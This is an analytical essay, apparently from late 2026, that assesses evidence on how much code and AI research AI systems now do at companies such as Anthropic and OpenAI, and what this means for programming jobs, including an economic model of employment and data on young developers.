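In November, METR published new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgment than on coding. In one test, the models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, the models scored philosophical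 arguments and did worse than people.

The gap is unsurprising given how developers train these models. Reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, works best where an automatic check can score each attempt. Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in AI capabilities and found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy. METR also chose most of its tasks because they are easy to check. The time-horizon chart has therefore tracked the kind of work that current training improves fastest, and AI's ability to do a programmer's other work may lag well behind.

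The size of the gap is disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style projections with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Naam converts the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, into a time horizon. For September 1, 2026, this gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

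The comparison is not quite fair, since METR never measured the 26.7 hours, and the best model of that date wasn't necessarily the one these employees were using. When Naam compares the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41, which is still a very large gap. An 80% threshold is also harsh for everyday work, because no model can reach it at any task length if more than a fifth of the requests are impossible as written. Naam discusses impossible tasks as an objection to his argument. But people at work do make impossible or half-explained requests, and a benchmark that leaves them out will overstate how much of the job an AI can take over. I would put more weight on Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the projections did, because a fixed share of bad requests doesn't explain slow growth as easily.

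### How much code Claude writes at Anthropic

Anthropic has published figures for the share of its code that Claude writes and for how much code each engineer contributes. The latest figures come from its October 2026 securities filing, which the news site Infobae covered.

| Period | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Claude's share of merged code |
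| May 2026 | Over 80% | Claude's share of lines merged into production |
| September 2026 | Over 90% | Claude's share of code contributions |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level | Lines merged per day by the typical engineer |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Over 45 times the 2024 level | Daily code contributed per engineer |

Merging code means adding it to the company's shared codebase. The turning point in February 2025 was the release of Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude edit and run code itself. With it, engineers no longer had to copy Claude's suggestions into their files.

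The rise from 80% to 90% may be smaller than it looks. For the May figure, Anthropic counted only lines merged into production that it could trace to Claude. Its leaders said at the time that the share was already 90% or more if scripts and experimental code were included. If the September figure includes that code, there may have been no rise.

The jump from 8 times to 45 times in a single quarter also isn't a reliable growth rate. The earlier figure is for the typical engineer. If the later one is an average over all engineers, a few people running many agents could raise it without much change for their colleagues. Some of the jump is probably real, because better models and more agents per engineer would raise both the typical figure and the average.

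The reported shares and volumes of code are hard to reconcile. Suppose an engineer wrote 100 lines a day in 2024. Eight times that is 800 lines, which leaves 160 if Claude wrote 80% of them. Forty-five times is 4,500 lines, which would leave 450 if Claude wrote 90%. It is hard to believe that engineers now type more than four times as much by hand as they did in 2024. One Anthropic employee said in the spring that they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months. Claude's share would have to be about 98% for the remainder to be no more than the original 100 lines. Alternatively, much of the remainder may never have been typed by hand, since Anthropic says that the lines it can't attribute to Claude include automatically generated code.

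Lines of code are a poor measure of output, because a programmer can solve a problem by writing a thousand lines or by deleting ten. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. People also ask for different things when code takes less effort to produce. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that they would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but nobody would have spent four years on them, so they shouldn't count as four years of the company's most important work.

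In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would have without it, on projects they would have been doing anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

The increase in code extends well beyond one company. GitHub, the site where most of the world's software developers store their work, received about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, about fourteen times the 2025 rate.

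### Trials of developer speed

A randomized trial can avoid the problem with lines of code by timing similar work with and without AI. METR ran the best-known one in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of about five years. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it slowed them down by 19%, as *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* notes. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them about 20%.

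Sonnet 3.7 had a time horizon of about an hour and a half, but this didn't mean it would help these developers, because METR measures horizons against people who are new to the code. The developers knew their projects very well and could often make a change quickly themselves, whereas the AI lacked their background and they had to check whatever it wrote.

That trial is out of date as a measurement of AI, since the models have improved enormously. Its finding that people misjudge their own speed may well hold for longer. The developers underestimated their own time by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff misjudged themselves by the same factor, their fourfold gain would shrink to about 2.7-fold. Nobody knows whether the error carries over to different people and much better tools, but Anthropic cites METR's research as one reason to discount its poll.

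METR then ran a follow-up with newer models and concluded that these do speed developers up materially, but it no longer trusts the method to measure by how much. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to make that work much faster and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand. AI cuts five of them to ten minutes each and makes no difference to the rest, so the true saving is 42%. If the developer keeps those five tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero. Because of this effect, METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the one in its raw data.

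Many developers now also run several agents on different tasks at once. If three one-hour tasks run side by side, the developer finishes three hours' worth of tasks in one hour, but timing each task separately doesn't capture this. METR is looking at other methods, such as automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. These have no comparison group, so somebody still has to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, and the developers in the first trial got that estimate wrong.

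The controlled evidence shows a slowdown turning into a speedup within about a year. It doesn't provide a reliable figure for late 2026, and it is far from confirming gains of 8 or 45 times.

### Code quality, maintenance and review

Code has to work, and other people have to be able to understand and change it later. Anthropic reports that Claude is rapidly getting better at writing code that works. Its success rate on the most open-ended tasks Anthropic staff gave it, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. In one such case, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting after another, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix, all in about two hours. The work would normally have taken two or three days.

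Another Claude model judges each of these sessions successful if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. This is a reasonable test of whether the user was satisfied that day, but it would miss a bug discovered three months later.

Anthropic is more tentative about whether the code is easy to build on. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026, though not all of them agree. The company expects it to be better than human code within a year. The staff's judgment is informal, and they work for the company that sells Claude, so a blind comparison of Claude's code with human code would be much stronger evidence.

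Evidence from outside Anthropic is less favorable. The news digest *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests, because of the code's quality or because it broke the project's conventions. Maintainers also reject many human contributions, so people would not necessarily have done better on every rejected change. The digest dates from April, and newer models may do better. The two findings could also both be true, since Anthropic's engineers can explain their conventions to Claude and send work back before they merge it, whereas the maintainers were judging finished changes. Still, the rejections mean that a high score on SWE-bench was never a good guide to how much usable code a model could produce.

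Maintenance is the hardest part to judge, because problems with it take years to appear. Claude wrote very little of Anthropic's code before February 2025, so almost all of its code there is less than two years old. Engineers haven't yet had to rework much of it after everyone has forgotten why it was written that way.

Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown, which is to be expected if each engineer contributes many times as much as in 2024. The company now has an automated Claude reviewer check proposed changes before they merge. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs that human engineers had missed and that led to earlier incidents on claude.ai.

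## Whether human programmers will still be needed

Many engineers at Anthropic now direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code themselves. From changes like this, people conclude that programmers are becoming unnecessary, which can mean three different things:

- Nobody types code any more. People describe what they want, and AI writes it.
- A company can do without programmers, because AI also designs the system, tests it and works out why it fails.
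- Fewer people earn a living as programmers.

People can stop typing code without any programmer losing a job. Programmers once wrote a computer's instructions by hand. Compilers, which translate more readable code into those instructions, took over that work long ago, and there are now far more programmers than there were then. But employment can fall long before any company can do without programmers, if each programmer gets much more done and customers don't want much more software.

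"Optimist" and "pessimist" add to the confusion because they can refer to what AI will be able to do or to whether that is good for people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is an optimist about the technology, which he expects to become better than almost all humans at almost everything, but he is worried about jobs. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa sees no cause for concern, largely because he thinks AI-written code shows that the technology is helpful, not that it has made a great leap.

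### Amodei's forecast about AI-written code

The best-known forecast in this debate is about how much code AI will write. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months. He added that a programmer would still need to specify what an app should do, make the overall design decisions and judge whether the design was secure. In a photo caption, Fortune (2025) dropped the "might" and stated that AI would be writing all code a year later. Amodei later complained that people thought he had been wrong because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers.

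Amodei hadn't specified whose code he meant. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, checked the forecast about seven months later in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, interpreting it charitably as a claim about Anthropic alone. It estimated that Claude was writing about half of the code that engineers merged there, and about 90% only on a minority of teams. Amodei had recently told an interviewer that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but then added that this applied to many teams, not uniformly.

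Anthropic reported that Claude's share of its code was over 80% in May 2026 and over 90% in September, so the 90% Amodei forecast probably came eight months to a year late even there. The forecast was much less accurate for professional programmers as a whole. But Claude's share at Anthropic had been in the low single digits just before he made the forecast, so he was right to expect a very large change.

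The share of code that AI writes has never been a good measure of how much companies need programmers. Redwood Research guesses that engineers whose AI writes 90% of their code are less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. Amodei now agrees that the share is a weak measure, and in early 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that writing 90% of the code and replacing 90% of the engineers are "worlds apart".

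### The case for replacement

Amodei expects AI to take over the rest of a programmer's job, as it took over typing the code. In the same interview he described stages in which AI writes 90% of the lines of code, then all of them. Next it does 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos, and later it does all of today's tasks. Even then, he says, engineers could find new, higher-level work managing the AI. Later still, he expects demand for software engineers to fall by 90%. He thought AI would be able to code from start to finish within one or two years.

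At the Council on Foreign Relations he had called the tasks AI can't yet do "little islands". While some of them remain, people who work on them get more done than ever, because AI handles everything else. But he expects AI to take over those tasks too, in every industry.

Anthropic expects people to stop writing code entirely and only review it once AI's code is as good as theirs. Many of its staff thought the two were about equal by May 2026, so the switch should already be happening. Review may not last long as a human job either. If reviewing code takes a quarter of the time writing it would, a person who reviews everything can produce at most four times as much as before, however fast the AI is. A company that wants more has to let AI do some of the reviewing, and Anthropic has started to do this.

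The company also claims that 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000, because each employee directs many agents. It thinks 100 people could eventually do the work of 10,000 or 100,000 if efficiency keeps compounding.

Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay, applies the argument to AI companies. Most of their research is a search for small gains, and much of that search is software engineering, which the essay expects AI to take over soon. It predicts that within a year or two, the workforce of each leading company will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI agents. The essay still leaves some work to people, such as dividing a company's computing power among rival projects, because this involves persuasion and office politics, which it considers much harder to automate than coding.

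Forecasters who expect AI to replace programmers estimate that it is still far from doing so. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), a forecast by the AI Futures Project, describes a simple model based on how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's median estimate of this speedup was twofold in August 2026. He expects it to be about twentyfold when a company would rather lose its engineers than its coding AI.

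### The case that programmers will stay

People who think human programmers will still be needed mostly accept that AI will write the code, but deny that writing code is most of the job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, the US government's guide to these occupations, says that writing code is not a developer's primary responsibility. Developers also work out what users need, plan how the pieces of a system will fit together and keep it running. If writing code takes a third of a developer's week and AI does all of it instantly, the developer becomes only one and a half times as productive.

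When a hospital wants a new appointment system, its managers probably haven't decided what should happen if two departments need the same room. They may not notice the question until somebody asks it, and a good developer asks before building anything.

Those who expect AI to replace programmers reply that AI can ask questions too. Anthropic says that engineers can already give Claude a vaguely described problem, and that people there supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. People still have to decide what they want, but the hospital's managers can do that themselves, so it isn't clear that the remaining work requires programmers.

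Someone also has to take responsibility for the result. If a payroll system underpays thousands of people, they will want a person or a company to answer for it, and an AI model can't be sued or dismissed. This is a good reason to expect that some people will keep approving important software, but a weaker reason to expect that many will. One engineer can sign off the work of a large team, and an employer could give the responsibility to a manager who has never written a program.

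The people responsible for a system need to understand it, which gets harder as AI does more of the work. One Anthropic employee described days when everything works and nothing they do seems to matter, and others when everything breaks and they realize they no longer know what they have been doing. A company that expects such breakdowns has a reason to keep people who can read the code.

Quality is another reason for doubt. As the previous section described, human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed one benchmark's automatic tests. People who expect AI to replace programmers think quality will improve as quickly as everything else has. Patel is less sure, because AI improves fastest at tasks that a computer can check. He argued to Amodei that if progress were limited to those tasks, AI might never do a software engineer's whole job. Amodei replied that models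 already carry over what they learn from checkable tasks to others, though he admitted that tasks a computer can't check were his one remaining source of fundamental uncertainty. If the skills carry over, AI should eventually be able to handle design and judgment too, but otherwise programmers will keep a large part of their job for many years.

Patel also asked why, if AI had made programmers so productive, the world wasn't seeing a renaissance of software. Amodei answered that large companies adopt new tools slowly. Their lawyers and security staff have to approve a coding agent, and then somebody has to introduce it to thousands of developers. Patel doubted that this fully explained it, since AI can read a company's files in minutes and should be easier to take on than a new employee. Activity on GitHub has surged since then, which weakens his objection but doesn't show how much of the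 new software people wanted.

Companies also have practical reasons to keep their programmers. AI as Normal Technology, a publication that expects AI to spread gradually like earlier technologies, argues that companies lose the knowledge they need to use AI well when they fire experienced staff. Firing people also costs money and damages morale, and it is usually unnecessary because enough people leave on their own within a few years.

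### What cheaper software does to employment

Even if each programmer can do far more, companies might hire more of them, because lower prices lead customers to buy more software. Whether this happens depends on how much demand grows when prices fall.

Suppose that AI makes programmers k times as productive and that the price of software falls in proportion, to 1/k of its old level. Economists measure the response of buyers by the price elasticity of demand, e. If e is 1.5, cutting the price by 1% makes people buy about 1.5% more. With a constant elasticity, buyers will want kᵉ times as much software as before. Each piece of software takes only 1/k as much of a programmer's time, so employment changes by a factor of:

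kᵉ × 1/k = k^(e − 1)

The table shows programming jobs as a percentage of their number before AI. Kokotajlo estimates a twofold gain for AI companies today and a twentyfold gain for the Automated Coder. Anthropic's eightfold figure is for code per engineer in spring 2026 and overstates the real gain.

| Productivity gain (k) | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 100% | 141% |
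| 8 | 35% | 100% | 283% |
| 20 | 22% | 100% | 447% |

The same eightfold gain can therefore eliminate nearly two thirds of the jobs or almost triple them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) likewise notes that higher productivity can raise or lower employment in an occupation, depending on how elastic demand is.

Nobody knows the elasticity of demand for software when prices fall this far. It may be high. Anthropic reports that now that its staff work faster, they have far more ideas for tools and projects than the company can pursue. Small businesses that could never afford custom software might start ordering it. But a company needs only one payroll system, however cheap they become, and people have only so much time to learn new programs. Demand could respond strongly to the first price drops and weakly to later ones.

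The formula also overestimates employment for programmers because it assumes that their time is the only cost of software. If their time is half the cost, and the other half, such as sales and computing, doesn't get any cheaper, an eightfold productivity gain cuts the price by only 44%. With an elasticity of 1.5, buyers then want about 2.4 times as much software, but each unit takes only an eighth as much labor, so employment falls to about 30% of its previous level. If the price fell by the full seven-eighths, employment would nearly triple at the same elasticity. The result would be similar to the 44% case if companies kept the savings as profit instead of lowering prices.

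A bigger problem with the formula is that it fails when AI can do the whole job. With an elasticity of 1.5, if AI does 95% of the work and people do the remaining 5%, each person is twenty times as productive and there are about four and a half times as many jobs. If AI does 99%, there are ten times as many. If AI then learns to do the last 1%, the formula would give an infinite number of jobs, but no programmers would be needed. Even if customers wanted a thousand times as much software, that demand could be met by adding chips. The formula applies only when AI is a tool that multiplies human work, and by then there is no human work left to multiply.

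People could still compete on price, but the cost of AI would limit their pay. The median software developer in the United States earns about $520 for an eight-hour day. If AI did the same day's work equally well for $20, few employers would pay a person much more than that.

Both sides would expect programming employment to grow while some tasks still need humans and demand for software is elastic, so growth is weak evidence against Amodei's view. A fall in employment is also ambiguous, because it could happen if demand is inelastic and AI is still only a useful tool.

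### What has happened to programming jobs so far

The number of programmers in the United States is still growing, but more slowly than before. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) identifies jobs that involve a lot of programming by combining a large household survey with a government database of what each occupation involves. These jobs account for roughly 3.7% of American workers, according to The Decoder, and their growth rate has nearly halved since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

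Crane and Soto, who work at the Federal Reserve, adjust for overall changes in the industries that employ coders and find that the slowdown was specific to coding jobs. AI as Normal Technology puts the slowdown at about 3 percentage points a year, relative to an estimate of growth without AI. It adds that the method doesn't capture self-employment, so some of the missing coders may have started their own businesses.

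After three years, such a slowdown leaves about 9% fewer jobs than there would otherwise have been. If AI caused all of it and had made the average programmer 1.2 times as productive, the formula above would imply an elasticity of about 0.5, or about 0.87 if AI had doubled productivity. Either would mean demand hasn't grown enough to keep everyone employed. But buyers take time to respond to lower prices, and AI is not the only possible cause of the slowdown.

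Young workers have had a much harder time than workers on average. The best-known evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who first published their study in August 2025 and have updated it since. They use records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample includes between 3.5 and 5 million workers at these firms. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do, and compare employment in each group by age.

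For workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026 in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is so about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. That gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by 6%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that companies have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The declines are largest in occupations where records of Claude use show that people hand whole tasks to AI. Where people mainly use AI to help them with a task, employment is flat or rising. Base pay has hardly changed.

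Software developers follow this pattern closely. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, updated monthly, shows large declines in employment for developers aged 22 to 25, smaller declines up to the mid-thirties and growth among older groups. Sivan's *Canaries in the AI-First Workplace* puts the fall for the youngest developers at 20% between October 2022 and July 2025. An occupation can evidently grow while becoming much harder to enter. One possible reason is that AI is better at what people learn from textbooks, which is most of what new graduates offer, than at what people learn from years of practice.

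AI has made job advertisements harder to interpret as a measure of hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI leads employers to post more vacancies with less intention of filling them.

### Whether AI is the cause

The most obvious problem with blaming AI for the fall in young developers' employment is timing. The fall began around the end of 2022, when, as SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, points out, AI models could do very little. *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026) cites a survey showing that even in August 2025, when over half of working-age Americans had used generative AI, they used it less at work than elsewhere. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab itself says that other causes probably explain the early declines. With the fullest set of adjustments, the effect becomes statistically significant only in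 2024.

Several other explanations are possible. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, which made it more expensive for companies to expand. Technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic and were cutting back. From 2022, a change in US tax law also stopped companies from deducting the full cost of developing software in the year they spent the money. Remote work may have made it harder to train beginners.

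Brynjolfsson and colleagues test these explanations. When they adjust for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs is still about 18%. That test isn't conclusive, because the measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. But the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked, which is harder to explain by interest rates alone. Leaving out technology companies, or all computer occupations, also makes little difference to the gap.

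This last result is good evidence that something beyond the technology slump is affecting young workers in general. But because the analysis excludes computer occupations, it can't show how much of the fall among young developers came from over-hiring or the tax change, which affected software companies more than most. AI's share of the decline may range from a small part to nearly all of it, depending on the occupation.

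Critics objected as soon as the first version appeared (Fortune, 2026), and some difficulties remain. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the 18% gap. The economists argue that this adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, because AI is good at what colleges teach, but the smaller gap could equally mean that educated young workers are struggling for some other reason. The most exposed occupations also did unusually well early in the pandemic, and 13 points of their 30-point relative decline since the mid-2020 peak only reversed that boom.

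The gap between 2022 and 2024 was also much smaller in a large government survey, at about 2 points compared with about 13 in ADP's payroll data. The survey's margin of error included zero. ADP's clients are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations, so its figures may not be typical of the country.

Researchers using online professional profiles and job advertisements found that remote work explained much of the apparent effect of AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same analysis on payroll data, AI exposure still predicted that companies would hire a smaller share of young people. Neither result comes from an experiment.

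AI seems likely to be reducing the hiring of young programmers now, but unlikely to have started the decline. The strongest evidence for a current effect is that the gap kept growing after the pandemic boom had reversed, and that it is largest where people hand their work over to AI.

### Official projections

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of software developer jobs to keep growing, from about 1.72 million in 2025 to 1.89 million in 2035. This is a 10% increase, compared with 3.5% for all occupations. The bureau expects companies to need developers for AI products, connected devices and computer security. Its projection a year earlier was higher, at 16% growth between 2024 and 2034, to 1.96 million jobs, according to O*NET OnLine.

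Occupations closer to pure coding are projected to do worse. WageDex's *Software Developer Job Outlook* (2026), which republishes the official data, lists growth of 3.8% for web developers and a fall of 7.3% for computer programmers, a separate and much smaller category of people who mainly write and test code. The government thus expects jobs to shift from writing code toward deciding what it should do.

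These numbers are not a forecast of what happens if AI keeps improving quickly, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) assume that technology will advance at its historical pace. The bureau says that its methods would be unlikely to give reasonable results if progress were much faster, and that it has no data for estimating how AI would affect different industries. It has begun to rank occupations by their exposure to AI, with web developers in the highest group, but TechInformed explains that the ranking doesn't indicate which jobs will disappear.

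Software development could lose a fifth of its jobs in about five years without layoffs if employers stopped hiring developers from outside the occupation. The government expects 95,300 openings for software developers each year, and about 78,000 of them, equal to 4.5% of the occupation's workforce, replace people who retire or change occupation. Almost all of the harm from such a hiring freeze would fall on people trying to start a career.

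## How much AI research AI can do

The second step toward the early dates, AI taking over research as well as programming, is much less advanced than the first. By late 2026, AI can do most of the engineering in a research project and often runs the experiments too. It is weaker at judging what the results mean and whether an approach is worth continuing, and people still choose nearly all the problems.

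### The steps of a research project

Suppose a team suspects that its models forget what they read early in training. The table follows this problem through six steps.

| Step | In this example | What AI does in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a problem | Decide that forgetting matters more than other problems | Very little |
| Propose an idea | Repeat some of the early text near the end of training | Suggests reasonable ideas, and has contributed to a few important ones |
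| Implement it | Write the code that repeats the text | Most of the work, though some kinds of code still defeat it |
| Run the experiment | Train models with and without the change | Starts runs, watches them and repairs many faults |
| Interpret the result | Work out whether a small gain is real | Does the analysis, but may conclude too much from too little |
| Decide what to do next | Try a larger model, change the idea or give up | Getting better at small choices, poor at abandoning a failing approach |

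OpenAI sorted the output of its coding agents into similar phases for a September report, *Research acceleration* (2026). Its researchers used agents more in every phase in August than in January, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring experiments. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote, partly because a decision to drop a project takes far fewer words than the code for one. But OpenAI also says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

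### Implementing ideas and running experiments

AI does best when a person has fixed the goal and a computer can measure success. An extreme case is a speed test that Anthropic repeats with new models, in which Claude rewrites the code that trains a small model, times it and tries again. A skilled person needs several hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged a 52-fold speedup eleven months later.

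The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, so this result doesn't make Claude 13 times as good as a researcher. Anthropic also warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. Engineers have already spent years optimizing the code for the largest models, so there is probably much less room to speed it up. The human figure also covers less than about a day of work, and a person with a month might achieve much more than a fourfold speedup.

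Models have also become good at reproducing published research. CORE-Bench tests this by giving a model a study's materials and having it repeat the analysis and check whether the findings hold up. According to Anthropic, success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to the benchmark's practical ceiling fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is easier than finding one, because somebody else has already chosen the question and shown that the experiment works.

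Agents have taken over much of the troubleshooting at OpenAI. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also post fewer requests in one of the main channels for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those requests have gone.

Even the programming part of AI research is far from fully automated. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published in November and subtitled "The jagged frontier", shows that agents' success varies widely by task. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded without human help at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but 25% of tasks that involved code for running finished models and serving them to users.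 Such code has to be very efficient and fit into a large existing system, which may explain some of the difference.

### OpenAI's "automated research intern"

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* traces the goal to October 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set deadlines of September 2026 for an intern and March 2028 for a more capable automated AI researcher.

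The definition leaves out how often the system must succeed and how much help it may have. In the six months before the announcement, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The November report counts only tasks that agents finished without human intervention.

| Estimated human time | Success without help, March 2026 | Success without help, October 2026 |
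|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

We can fit METR's type of curve to these figures, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges. The task length at which agents succeed half the time rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. That is close to the pace METR finds on its own tasks, but from a much lower starting point. On the October curve, agents would complete a two-day task without help only about a fifth of the time. Two points make a very rough curve, but the "intern" evidently still needs supervision on the longer tasks in OpenAI's definition.

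Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which jobs agents do well and no longer handing over the others, which would raise the success rate even if the models stayed the same. OpenAI cautions that what people delegate may have changed. Such changes could also lower the success rate, because people who trust their agents more may give them harder work. OpenAI's September report describes researchers delegating longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on.

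The amount of work researchers give to AI agents has grown faster than the agents' success rates. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor. By October, the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). eWeek points out that the earlier figure measures how much work people give to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Agent workdays also include time spent on ideas that fail.

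OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. Taken literally, the headcount answer means that six people with agents are worth ten without them, a gain of about 1.7-fold. The question was hypothetical, but this gain is far smaller than the counts of agent hours suggest.

### What it means for Claude to lead 26% of the work

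Anthropic estimated in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. It published the estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to help the public follow how much AI is doing to build its own next version.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured AI's involvement in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI was involved. A separate Claude model rated the result on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement through assistance, collaboration and AI leading the work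 to full autonomy.

Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a broad request while a person only supervises. For example, it might find out why a data pipeline has broken, fix it, test the fix and then ask an engineer whether to deploy it. In August, Claude did no category of work fully autonomously, but it was at least a collaborator on over 90% of the work.

The figure rose from under 1% to 26% in six months partly because a task counts in full once Claude does most of it, so a small improvement can add a whole task to the total. About two thirds of the work is now at the level just below that threshold, so the figure could jump again after a modest improvement in the models. It could also stall if the remaining tasks are much harder to hand over.

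The index weights each task by how much human working time it takes, as The Rundown AI notes, so an hour spent deciding what a team will do for the next three months counts for much less than a day of debugging. This is reasonable for measuring how much labor AI has taken over, but it makes the index a poor guide to who is responsible for the progress. EconoTimes makes a similar point in the title of its article *Anthropic’s Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026). Claude also produced the ratings, using the records of the company that sells it, so an outside check would help.

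### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tried to measure judgment more directly, using sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when a researcher chose a direction that led nowhere useful before the session got back on track. It gave various Claude models the work up to that moment and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the researcher's choice or the proposal was better.

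Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The level of the win rate means little by itself because Anthropic chose moments when the person had gone wrong. On another 127 moments when the person's next move was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If every decision a researcher makes resembled one group or the other, Claude's suggestions would be better overall only if the researcher went wrong in more than two thirds of them, and professional researchers presumably go wrong less often than that.

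The comparison also favors the model because the judge knew that the human's direction had failed, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, which might have failed too. A fairer test would carry out both choices and compare the results. Still, the same bias applied to every model, so it doesn't explain why newer ones did better.

### A whole project with an automatic score

The safety project that Anthropic gave to a team of Claude agents, published in April 2026, was a whole investigation. The question was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of a gap that the agents closed:

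gap recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak supervisor's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, recovering half the gap would mean scoring 70. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing.

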